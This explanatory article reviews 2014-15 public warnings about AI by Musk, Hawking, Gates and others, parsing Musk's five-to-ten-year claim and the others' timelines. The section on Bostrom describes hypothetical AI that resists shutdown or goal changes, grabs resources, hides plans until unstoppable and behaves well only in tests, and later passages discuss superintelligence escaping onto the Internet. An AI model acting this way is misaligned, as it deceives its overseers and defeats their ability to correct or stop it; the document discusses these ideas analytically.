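# Dated AI warnings by Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and other public figures, 2014 to 2015

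## Who warned about AI in 2014 and 2015, and what prompted them?

In 2014 and 2015 several famous people from technology and science warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day endanger humanity. The best known were Elon Musk, head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking; Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft; and Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple. None of them did AI research, though some AI researchers signed or co-wrote warnings with them. A few of the warnings included a timeframe. Musk made the boldest of these in November 2014, when he wrote that "something seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, or ten at most.

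John Brockman, who ran the science website Edge, cited two earlier warnings in his introduction to *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had written in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and the cosmologist Martin Rees had published a book on similar dangers in 2003.

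*Narrow AI* is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as recognising faces or playing chess. A narrow system may improve with practice, but, as Schilling explains in *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*, it cannot change the objective its makers gave it. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), or human-level AI, can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so a disaster from which civilisation recovers does not count, however many people it kills. A *timeline* is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, given as a date, a range or a set of probabilities. A *dated claim* is a statement about the future that gives or implies a time limit, so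 that someone can later check it.

### What AI could do in 2014

Every AI system in use in 2014 was narrow, meaning it was limited to particular tasks. The excitement at the time came from deep learning, a method that trains a neural network, which is a program made of many layers of simple units. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large set of examples.

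Its best-known success was in recognising images. ImageNet, an annual contest that began in 2010, gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested their programs on new ones. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if all five were wrong. The winning error rate in 2010 was 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a deep network with 60 million adjustable numbers and got 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes that result as a turning point. The vast majority of entrants used deep networks the next year, and in 2014 a Google team reduced the error rate to 6.7%.

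People make errors on about 5.1% of the same pictures, an estimate based on 1,500 of them. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, just under the human figure. The paper warned against reading too much into this. The network was good at telling 120 breeds of dog apart, which most people cannot do, but it got nearly half of the letter openers wrong. It also failed on pictures that people find easy, especially when the answer depended on context or knowledge of the world.

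The other famous system of the time was a program that learned to play Atari 2600 video games, built by DeepMind, a British start-up. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave it the raw pixels, the score and the list of possible moves, but not the rules. The program estimated the total reward still to come after each move, then corrected that estimate using the points it gained plus its estimate for the next screen. It trained this way for ten million frames. With the same design for all seven games, it beat an expert human player at three of them: Breakout (168 points on average, against 31), Enduro and Pong.

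The system did very badly at games that call for a long plan. It averaged 1,705 points at Seaquest, where the human player had 28,010. Mnih and colleagues described its play at Beam Rider as close to human level, which seems generous for 4,092 points against the human's 7,456. Games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player goes a long time without any reward, remained unsolved for years, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

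Language technology was further behind. In late 2014, Lanier, who had worked on face recognition, described machine translation as readable and useful, but dependent on new examples every day from millions of human translators. He listed full conversation with a computer and fully self-driving cars among the things AI's promoters kept promising too early.

On 27 January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying the AI company DeepMind. The AFP report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put the rumoured price at $400 million to $500 million. Google was also setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Within days, the sale prompted a warning from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He welcomed the ethics board but said that computers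 might take over jobs faster than new ones appeared, the Oxford Martin School reported.

### Bostrom's argument

Armstrong's director at the institute was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* supplied much of the reasoning behind the warnings. It came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September, as Chen (2014) notes in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, and it became a best-seller.

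The core of the argument is older than the book. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system could be superb at planning and have no goal except counting grains of sand. He added that almost any goal gives a capable planner the same intermediate aims. It has reason to avoid being switched off or having its goal rewritten, and to acquire computing power, better technology and raw material, which nearly always help. His standard example, which he described in August 2014 to Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. People might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into clips, so even without malice it works towards a future with a great many clips and no people. Limiting the order to 1,000 clips does not solve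 the problem, because the machine can always spend more resources on checking its count. A kinder-sounding goal may be no safer. A passage from the book, which a page at Manchester University in Indiana reprints as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. It is helpful and charming while that is its best method, and then it works out how to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Such a system would have reason to hide the plan until nobody could stop it, so good behaviour in early tests would prove little.

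Bostrom qualified this argument. A system with no easy way to gather resources, or with rivals of similar strength, might find that expansion wasn't worth the effort. His argument also gives no date, so anyone who wanted to add a deadline had to find it elsewhere. It concerns what a superintelligence would have reason to do, whether it was built in 2030 or 2130. When Miles asked whether superintelligence was impossible to control, Bostrom said control would be extremely difficult and talked about what might be possible if superintelligence didn't arrive until the second half of the century. Asked later how to prepare, he said that perhaps six people in the world were working full time on the control problem.

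### The warnings in order

Most of the people who warned about AI in 2014 and 2015 did not try to give a timeline. The table lists the main public statements from those two years and any timeline each included.

| Date | Who and where | Main point | Timing given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2014 | Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, newspaper article | Creating AI could be the last big event in human history | "The coming decades" |
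| June 2014 | Hawking, HBO television | AI could be a real danger | "The not-too-distant future" |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk, CNBC television | "Scary outcomes" are possible | None |
| 2 August 2014 | Musk, Twitter | AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | None |
| Early October 2014 | Musk, Vanity Fair summit | A self-improving system could have a harmful goal | None |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk, MIT | AI is probably the biggest existential threat | None |
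| November 2014 | Musk, comment on Edge | Something seriously dangerous may happen | Five years, ten at most |
| December 2014 | Hawking, BBC | Full AI could end the human race | None |
| January 2015 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | Research should keep AI robust and beneficial | None |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates, Reddit | Superintelligence is a concern | A few decades |
| March 2015 | Wozniak, newspaper interview | Computers will take over from humans | None |
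| May 2015 | Hawking, London conference | Computers will overtake humans | Within 100 years |
| July 2015 | Open letter on autonomous weapons | Weapons that pick their own targets are close | Years, not decades |
| October 2015 | Hawking, Reddit | The danger is competence, not malice | None |

None of the fourteen warnings gives a calendar year. Eight give no timing, including Hawking's starkest, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", which the World Economic Forum (2014) quoted from the BBC. Two more use phrases too vague to check. One is Hawking's "not-too-distant future", from a comedy programme, which International Business Times repeated in *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*. The other four give some kind of time span, but only Musk on Edge and Hawking in London gave a number. The weapons letter concerned narrow systems and had little to do with superintelligence.

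### The warnings that carried no date

The first statement in the table is a short article by Hawking and three other scientists, prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film with Johnny Depp about a superhuman machine mind that was showing in April 2014. Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a well-known AI textbook. Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Wilczek had a Nobel prize. The Huffington Post ran the article as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. The Independent published the British version, *Stephen Hawking*, on 1 May, and its headline named only Hawking, the most famous of the four.

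They opened with recent achievements such as self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and phone assistants like Siri. All of these were narrow AI, and the four expected them to seem minor compared with what was coming. They then discussed the risks, from nearest to most distant. Weapons that choose their own targets came first, followed by an economy with both great wealth and great dislocation, and then superintelligence. They argued that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine of superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had pointed out in 1965. Such a machine could eventually out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and build weapons that people do not understand. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term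 impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

Both parts of that case are about what is possible, and neither indicates when it might happen. The article comes closest to giving a date when it compares AI to an alien arrival. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, the four wrote, nobody would just promise to leave the lights on, yet people were treating AI in roughly that way, with little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes. A reader could take "a few decades" as a forecast for AI, but the four do not commit to one.

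Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was among the institutes they named. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on its advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when the article appeared. According to CSER, Musk had joined the board some months before his October remarks. Several of the people who gave warnings belonged to the same small circle, and Musk was recommending Bostrom's book, so there were fewer independent judgements than names.

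Musk's own remarks began with a question about his investments. He had put money into DeepMind before Google bought it, and had joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain. On CNBC on 17 June, he said he was not after a return and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" (Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk*). He brought up the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer tries to wipe out humanity, and then the Monty Python line that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. When a host asked which dangers anyone could do something about, he said he did not know. At this stage he seems to have been generally uneasy about unexpected results, with no particular mechanism in mind.

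By August 2014 Musk had been reading Bostrom. He recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter, a month before its American release, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", an outcome he called "increasingly probable". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces both tweets with the date 3 August, while American accounts date the first 2 August because of the time difference. The comparison with nuclear weapons is about how bad the harm could be. "Increasingly probable" is a claim about likelihood, but it can't be tested because Musk gave no starting probability or end date.

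Musk came closest to Bostrom's argument in early October, at a Vanity Fair event in San Francisco. He told the writer Walter Isaacson that nobody realised how quickly AI was advancing, and that a system that kept improving itself would have a very bad effect if its goal was harmful to humanity. His example, in Geier (2014), *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, was a spam filter that concludes that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people, which makes the same point as the paper-clip machine. He also doubted that Mars would be a refuge, since the trouble would probably follow people there.

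Then on 24 October, at an MIT conference on aeronautics, an audience member asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether it was "even close to being ready for primetime". The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* has the full exchange. Musk said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably that". He was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international. He compared developing AI to summoning a demon, as in the stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control it and is wrong. He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be a puppy dog by comparison.

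News coverage soon dropped Musk's hedges. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, without "probably" in the headline, and Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported his call for an international regulatory framework. Neither gave a date for AI's arrival because Musk had not given one. The questioner had asked what he thought of AI and, more or less directly, how close it was, but Musk answered only the first part. He gave a numerical estimate about three weeks later, in his comment on Edge.

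## What exactly did Elon Musk claim would happen within five to ten years?

The comment began as a private email. On 14 November 2014 Edge published *The Myth of AI*, in which Lanier named Musk and Hawking among the people whose fears he thought misguided. John Brockman invited replies of up to 500 words, and Musk emailed his views to Brockman. *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* (Benson, 2014) reported on 17 November that the email had gone up on the site by accident and that Brockman had then taken it down. By that time a visitor had posted a screenshot of it to Reddit. Edge's list of the eighteen people who replied to Lanier does not include Musk.

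Other outlets reported that Musk posted the comment himself and then thought better of it. *Elon Musk claims robots could kill us all in FIVE YEARS* (2014), a Daily Mail story, raised the possibility that he deleted it for fear of mockery. If the message was an email that Brockman put up and took down, its removal is poor evidence that Musk had second thoughts. Musk still sounded convinced on 19 November, when he had dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house with Facebook executives and researchers who tried to talk him out of his fears. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told them, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a guest whose account appears in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018).

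For a day or two it was uncertain whether Musk had written the comment. On LessWrong, a discussion site where many members worried about AI risk, one reader guessed that a crank had sent it in his name, partly because "10 years at most" seemed too overconfident and clumsy for Musk. His representatives then told the technology site Re/code that the comment was genuine but that he had not intended it for publication, as Chuck Bednar reported for redOrbit. They added that Musk planned a longer blog post, and Dataconomy's *Tesla Motors and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk Expresses Concern* (2014) reported that it would come soon. The post seems never to have appeared, which leaves Musk's whole explanation of his date at fewer than 140 words.

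### Which wording is right

The copies in circulation differ in two places. Some include a sentence in which Musk calls himself "normally super pro technology" and says he had never raised the issue until recent months. This sentence appears in Benson's report, in the Daily Mail story and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, which both reproduced the screenshot, and in KitGuru's *Elon Musk thinks that we should be worried about AI technology*, which drew on the Reddit copy. It is missing from the LessWrong post *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, Business Insider and IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

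All three shorter copies run two clauses together as "fast-it", and the LessWrong and Business Insider copies both have "The" instead of "They". These shared typing errors suggest a common source, perhaps a hasty transcript or an earlier version of the Edge page. The outlets that worked from the screenshot are better evidence, so the sentence belongs in the text.

The other difference is that SlashGear quotes Musk as writing about progress in "artificial general intelligence", while Dataconomy, LessWrong, Business Insider and IBTimes all have "artificial intelligence". The majority is probably right, because Musk immediately explained in brackets that he was not referring to narrow AI, which he would hardly have needed to do if he had just written "general". The difference matters little, since the bracketed remark rules out narrow AI either way.

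### The comment phrase by phrase

Musk excluded narrow AI, which covered every AI system in use in 2014, so he can only have meant progress towards general systems, such as DeepMind's Atari program. People already disagreed about whether that program counted as progress towards AGI. A LessWrong reader with a technical background in AI called DeepMind's work firmly narrow and saw hurdles that would take longer than five or ten years to clear. Another reader thought that a program able to learn such a wide range of problems was AGI of a kind, and that if it was easy to control, this was good news about AGI. Musk put the exclusion in brackets in his sentence about the pace of progress, and his sentence about danger has no such limit. Byron Reese, writing later in Entrepreneur, took the exclusion to cover the warning too, which is the more natural reading because Musk went on to discuss superintelligences.

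Musk wrote that progress was "growing at a pace close to exponential", but he did not say what quantity he meant. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, for example by doubling each year. When a LessWrong reader asked what could be measured, the suggestions included the number of researchers, the length of citation chains between papers, and how much faster new methods complete set tasks, which would all produce very different curves.

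Even with an agreed measure, exponential growth alone doesn't determine a date. Suppose that capability doubles every *T* years and that serious danger begins at *K* times the present level. The wait is then *T* × log₂ *K* years. If capability doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in five years and 1,024-fold in ten, but a million-fold increase takes about 20 years. Musk gave neither number, so he could have been right about the growth and badly wrong about the deadline. In the article itself, Lanier had made much the same objection to claims that science would soon understand the brain. He argued that you can't infer from acceleration that you will arrive soon if you don't know the terrain.

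Musk gave no numbers and appealed instead to inside knowledge, writing that nobody without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had any idea how fast things were moving. He had some exposure himself. He met Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, at a conference in 2012 and, after they talked, invested $5 million in the company as a way of monitoring it, according to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. But Google had owned DeepMind for almost ten months by the time of the email, and whatever Musk knew of its latest work probably came from personal contacts. He did not mention his stake in Vicarious.

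An investor may well see results before the public does, and the LessWrong post gave Musk some credit for that. One reader there replied that sitting in on demonstrations and chatting with chief executives does not make anyone an expert. Another asked whether DeepMind was doing anything outsiders had not heard about. The only work anyone named in reply was on neural Turing machines (networks with a separate memory they can write to and read from) and deep reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari program, and neither was secret.

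More seriously, people with far more exposure than Musk did not all share his alarm. Metz reported that in 2018 Hassabis still found Musk's views extreme and talked of preparing for "when things get serious in the decades to come". This was four years after the email, and Hassabis had a company to defend, but it shows that inside knowledge of DeepMind did not by itself lead to a date five or ten years off. Musk appealed to his own access again in July 2017, when he told American state governors that he had access to "the very most cutting edge AI" and that people should be really concerned (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*).

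In an email from mid-November 2014, Musk wrote, awkwardly, that "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", then added "10 years at most". Taken literally, this places the risk within five years but doesn't say that something dangerous will happen. However, people use "at most" to set the latest date for something they expect, and it sounds much more confident than "risk". The five years ended in mid-November 2019 and the ten in mid-November 2024.

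Musk gave the clearest hint of what he feared near the end. He wrote that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken "great steps to ensure safety", but believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones from "escaping into the Internet". He doubted this, closing with "That remains to be seen". So he was picturing a system far more capable than people that escapes its makers' control, which is close to Bostrom's scenario. He did not write that such systems would exist by 2024, though a reader could easily get that impression.

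The idea that an AI might escape started the sharpest argument on LessWrong. One commenter, who was developing an AI system, insisted that a programmer can build an agent whose goals never include leaving its box. Another replied that this may be true of a system you build yourself, but asked how sure you could be after twenty rounds of systems designing their successors. This commenter added that self-modification could be forbidden, but teams would be strongly tempted to use clever machines to build cleverer ones, and only one team had to give in. The developer did not dispute Musk's timing and expected better-than-human performance on a wide set of tests by 2018, but thought the danger was pseudo-scientific.

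### Why the claim is hard to test

Musk forecast a risk and gave no probability, so ten years without the event would not clearly prove him wrong, as they would if he had said it *would* happen within that time.

Musk's word "risk" would suit a 10% chance of an AI disaster within ten years, while "10 years at most" sounds more like a 95% chance. The difference affects how much ten years without a disaster should count against the forecast. If one forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 10% and another at 0.1%, they give a decade without one chances of 90% and 99.9%. After such a decade, an observer who had trusted them equally should favour the second by only about 53 to 47. If the first had said 95%, the observer should favour the second by about 20 to 1.

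"Seriously dangerous" has no defined threshold either. The LessWrong post noted that many possible disasters would be worse than the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, but less severe than a superintelligence turning the universe into paper clips. On this view, a disaster well short of superintelligence could make Musk's prediction correct.

One reader went further and listed harms from narrow AI that would be enough. Software might help black-market chemists invent drugs faster than regulators could ban them. Bots might eliminate 10% of jobs and cause massive unrest. Programs might also match people at solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and so wreck anonymous communication online. Others objected that these were ordinary problems of new technology, like deaths and injuries from cars, which ordinary policy could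 handle. They also thought the list was off topic, because Musk was plainly worried about software getting out of control.

The captcha example then led to a long argument, and readers couldn't agree on whether even this specific harm would be a crisis. The reader who proposed it said bots could flood anonymous networks until nobody could use them. A sceptic replied that captchas were never the main defence against spam, and that email had largely beaten it by other means. The counterargument was that email filters can block a sender's network address, but a fully anonymous network has no addresses to block.

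### Three readings and two deadlines

The comment can bear at least three meanings, and whether Musk was right depends on which one a reader picks.

- On the *event reading*, a seriously dangerous event would occur by the time limit.
- On the *capability reading*, AI able to cause serious harm would exist by the time limit, whether or not it had caused any.
- On the *risk reading*, the chance of serious harm would stop being negligible by the time limit.

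The table sets out how each would come out at the two deadlines.

| Reading | True by a deadline if | Not true by mid-November 2019 | False at mid-November 2024 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI has been a main cause of a seriously dangerous event | The five-year figure fails, but the ten-year limit is still open | No such event has occurred |
| Capability | At least one existing system could cause serious harm, through misuse or by acting on its own | The same | Even the most advanced systems could not do so |
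| Risk | Well-informed people have good grounds to put the chance of serious harm above a stated minimum | The same | The chance is still negligible on the best evidence |

Musk left open whether narrow systems count and how bad the harm must be, so anyone using the table has to decide both. His remark in brackets suggests that narrow systems don't count, and a strict test would include only general systems or something close to them. It would also require a threat to civilisation, or at least a powerful system outside anyone's control. A loose test might accept many deaths, or economic damage on a national scale, from AI of any kind.

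The two readings also require different evidence. News reports and accident investigations can settle the event reading, although people may dispute how far AI was the cause. The capability reading requires tests of what systems can do. One LessWrong reader proposed a bet close to this reading, since it depended on whether AGI arrived and not on whether it did any harm. Musk would get $100 immediately and pay back an enormous sum if there was no AGI in ten years. The reader wanted to pay in advance because someone who expects a catastrophe can't expect to collect afterwards.

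If Musk meant only that there would be a risk of something dangerous happening, no observation can conclusively show whether he was right. The evidence would be expert estimates, near misses and the precautions that companies and governments think worth paying for. The claim is also nearly empty if even a tiny chance counts as a risk, since some people would have put the chance above zero in 2014.

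The three readings differ in strength. If AI has caused a serious disaster, then AI capable of causing one exists. If such AI exists, the risk is hardly negligible, unless the safeguards around it are extremely good. The reverse does not follow, so the claim could be false on the event reading and still be true on the other two. The risk reading fits the literal wording best and requires the least to come true. The remark about companies trying to control superintelligences fits the capability reading better. The word "happening" suggests an event, but reading the claim as a firm prediction of one means ignoring the word "risk".

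### What the headlines added

Much of the press dropped it. Business Insider's headline was "Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years", and the article said robots might decide for themselves that it was sensible to start killing people. Musk had mentioned neither robots nor killing. The article also recalled his spam-filter example from October, which may be the source of the robot claim. In *He Thinks Killer Robots Are Coming By 2019*, Samin attributed to Musk the reasoning that robots would conclude humans are obsolete or harmful and choose to exterminate them, but none of this is in his comment.

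More sober outlets also had to choose how to read Musk's claim. IBTimes reported that the world would develop "seriously dangerous" AI in five years, which is the capability reading. According to redOrbit's headline, Musk predicted a catastrophic event that "Will Occur Within 10 Years", which is the event reading stated as a certainty. In the opening sentence, though, Bednar kept the word "risk" and wrote that the danger was possibly as near as five years away.

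Most of the headlines also used only the five-year figure, and Reese treated 2019 as the year the claim came due. This made five years the deadline and left out the ten-year limit that Musk gave immediately afterward. Years later, a reader returned to the LessWrong page to say that the prediction had been wrong, "happily", and another pointed out that the ten-year part was still open.

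## What dates did Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others give?

None of the other well-known figures who gave warnings set a deadline close to Musk's for danger from general AI. Hawking talked about a century, Gates put "a few decades" in the middle of a sequence of events, and Wozniak gave no timeframe. News reports sometimes presented these loose phrases as deadlines and sometimes left out the timing, so the original wording matters as much here as it does for Musk.

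### Hawking and the hundred years

Hawking gave no date in his starkest warning, which he made in December 2014 when asked about his new speech system. Intel had built the system, which learned how he thought and suggested his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that such primitive AI had been very useful, but that he feared the consequences of a machine that could match or surpass people. He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

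The only forecast of timing in the article came from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, not from Hawking. Carpenter thought that the computing power and algorithms for full AI were a long way off, but he still expected it within the next few decades and was betting that it would be a good thing.

Hawking was just as vague with the Financial Times. He repeated what he had said on HBO, that AI could be a real danger in the "not-too-distant future", but added that it would have to be able to design improvements to itself. He was evidently willing to give a number for a technology when he thought he had one, since in the same interview, reproduced in the Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he estimated that people would wait about 18 years to see any benefit from genetic engineering.

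Hawking gave a date for AI in May 2015, at Google's Zeitgeist conference in London. Two versions of his sentence are in circulation. In the longer extract that Tech Monitor published, he argued from the steady doubling of computer speed and concluded that "computers are likely to overtake humans with intelligence within the next 100 years". CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* has "Computers will overtake humans with AI at some within the next 100 years", which omits "likely" and is obviously missing a word after "some". The CIO article seems to be a report by the technology site Techworld, since Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) credits Techworld with a passage that also appears in CIO. Salon's version adds "point" after "some", which makes the quotation look sound, but it also omits "likely".

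Tech Monitor's version is probably closer to what Hawking said, because it includes the steps of his argument and uses complete sentences. If he said "will", he was certain that the event would happen by May 2115, but if he said "likely", he only thought it probable.

In both versions, "within 100 years" makes 2115 the latest date, and AI could overtake people at any time before then. As an illustration, assume that "likely" means a 70% chance over the century and that the chance is the same every year. That works out to about 1.2% a year, or about 11% by 2025 and 45% by 2065. Hawking gave no such figures, but someone who agreed with him could think that AI might well overtake people within a working lifetime.

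Some coverage treated this latest possible date as the expected one. Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* says in its opening lines that "Humans have 100 years left before the robots take over". This has almost the opposite practical meaning, because it implies that there is no need to hurry.

Press coverage changed the event Hawking had predicted as well as its timing. He had said that computers would overtake humans in intelligence, and his next sentence was about making sure that their goals were aligned with ours when that happened. He treated being outsmarted and losing control as separate things, and thought something could be done about the second, but the headlines combined them. Ubergizmo (2015) went furthest, reporting that Hawking had predicted that machines would become sentient and try to destroy the human race, as in the *Terminator* films,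 within the next 100 years. MailOnline's headline was *Our robot overlords will take over in 100 YEARS* (2015), although the article began more carefully, with a robot uprising that "may" be coming. The article also repeated Musk's five-year deadline, without explaining that his deadline and Hawking's were for different events.

Tech Monitor's extract contains another possible date that few people noticed. Hawking listed some recent achievements in AI and said they would probably pale against what "the coming decade" would bring. Read literally, this is a forecast for the ten years to 2025. But he was reusing a line from his 2014 newspaper article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, which said "the coming decades", so the "s" may have been left out by mistake.

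Hawking said most about timing in October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A recent graduate in AI asked whether his warnings were about current breakthroughs or about preparing early for something in the distant future. "The latter," Hawking replied. He added that AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would or would not happen in their lifetime. He thought that working out how to make AI beneficial might take decades, so the work should start at once rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

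This fits the London talk if Hawking said "likely" there, because a person can think something will probably happen within a century and still reject any claim of certainty about the next 50 years. It fits less well with the countdown headlines, and in the same session Hawking agreed with a teacher of AI that the media "often misrepresent what is actually said". His advice would also apply to a confident claim that human-level AI was ten years away. However, he did not mention Musk's comment, and Musk had written about danger without giving a date for human-level AI.

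### Gates's sequence

Gates had once seemed to think the problem was very distant. In May 2013 an Australian television audience asked him whether AI would ever surpass the human mind. He said it would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says", according to Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*. Kurzweil, an inventor and writer known for predicting early dates, expected human-level AI in 2029, then 16 years away. Five times that is 80 years, or 2093 at the earliest, but Gates's remark was offhand, so 2093 is not a considered forecast.

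By January 2015 Gates's timescale was shorter. In an interview published on 21 January, which the LessWrong post *Bill Gates* quotes, he told the journalist Steven Levy that AI posed two threats. The first was that machines would replace workers quickly enough to upset employment. He did not expect this to be a dramatic problem in the next ten years, but thought it could be in the next 20 to 30. The second, which he called longer-term, was strong AI (another name for AGI) that controls resources and has goals that conflict with human goals. He did not say how many years away that was.

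A week later, on 28 January, Gates took questions on Reddit, and one user asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* gives his answer in full. He said that machines that are not superintelligent would first do a lot of jobs, which should be good if people manage it well. Then, "a few decades after that", the intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern".

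Gates was more specific about the nearer future. Another user asked him what personal computing would look like in 2045. His reply appears in *My Third AMA* (Gates, 2015), a repost of his write-up of the session. He expected more progress in the next 30 years than ever before. He wrote that "even in the next 10", vision, speech understanding and translation would be "very good". Robots would also master mechanical tasks such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient, and once they could see and move easily, people would use them very extensively. He described a Microsoft project, the Personal Agent, that would remember everything and help its user find things and decide what to pay attention to.

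These predictions were due by January 2025, though that deadline may not apply to the robot tasks. The phrase "in the next 10" appears in the sentence about vision, speech and translation, while the sentence about fruit and patients has no time limit. Most readers would apply the ten years to both, as Design News (2015) did when it quoted the two sentences together, but a defender of Gates could argue that the robots had until 2045. Gates also set a higher standard for the robot tasks, which he said would be "solved", than for translation, where software can be "very good" and still make many mistakes.

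#### Turning "a few decades" into years

The date for the concern about superintelligence depends on when the jobs phase begins and how long a few decades is. This estimate assumes that the phase begins between 2015, when Gates was writing, and 2025, by which time he expected robots to be capable of several kinds of physical work, and that a few decades means 20 to 40 years. The earliest date is then 2015 + 20 = 2035, and the latest is 2025 + 40 = 2065.

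Other assumptions are about as reasonable. If "a few" means at least three, the range starts at 2045. "After that" could also mean after job losses have become serious, which Gates had told Levy might happen in 20 to 30 years, or between 2035 and 2045. Adding the same 20 to 40 years gives 2055 to 2085. Gates's answer doesn't show which reading is right, because he dated the second stage only relative to the first, so a delay in the jobs phase would also delay the concern. But even 2035 is more than ten years after Musk's outer limit.

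Gates also did not predict a disaster for any of these years. He said AI would by then be strong enough to worry about, which could be true for a long time without anything going wrong.

Press reports differed in whether they included Gates's timing. The Fiscal Times (2015) reported that he thought the danger was a long way off, and mentioned his view that programming was a safe career for now. The Week's *Bill Gates* had the headline "Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans", which left out the decades he expected to pass first. Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans* misquoted him as being in the camp that is "super concerned about artificial intelligence". He had written that he was concerned about super intelligence, so moving the word "super" made him sound more alarmed, and about AI in general.

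#### Did Gates share Musk's deadline?

Ten weeks after Musk's comment on Edge, Gates wrote on Reddit that he agreed with Musk "and some others", but his other answers make it very unlikely that he accepted Musk's five-to-ten-year limit. He expected machines to do a lot of jobs long before their intelligence became a concern, and he did not expect even job losses to be dramatic within ten years. A LessWrong reader commented at the time that an AI that can't compete in the job market probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. Gates did agree with Musk that the danger was real and that people were wrong to dismiss it.

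Other readers of that post worried that a distant date would give Gates an excuse to do nothing. One of them answered that catastrophic effects of climate change were also unlikely within ten years, and Gates was already spending heavily on clean energy. Another reader quoted Gates's reason, which was that he wanted to start early on whatever had a long lead time. Hawking used the same reasoning on Reddit that October. Both men thought research should start immediately even if the danger was several decades away, so the strength of their concern is weak evidence of how soon they expected trouble.

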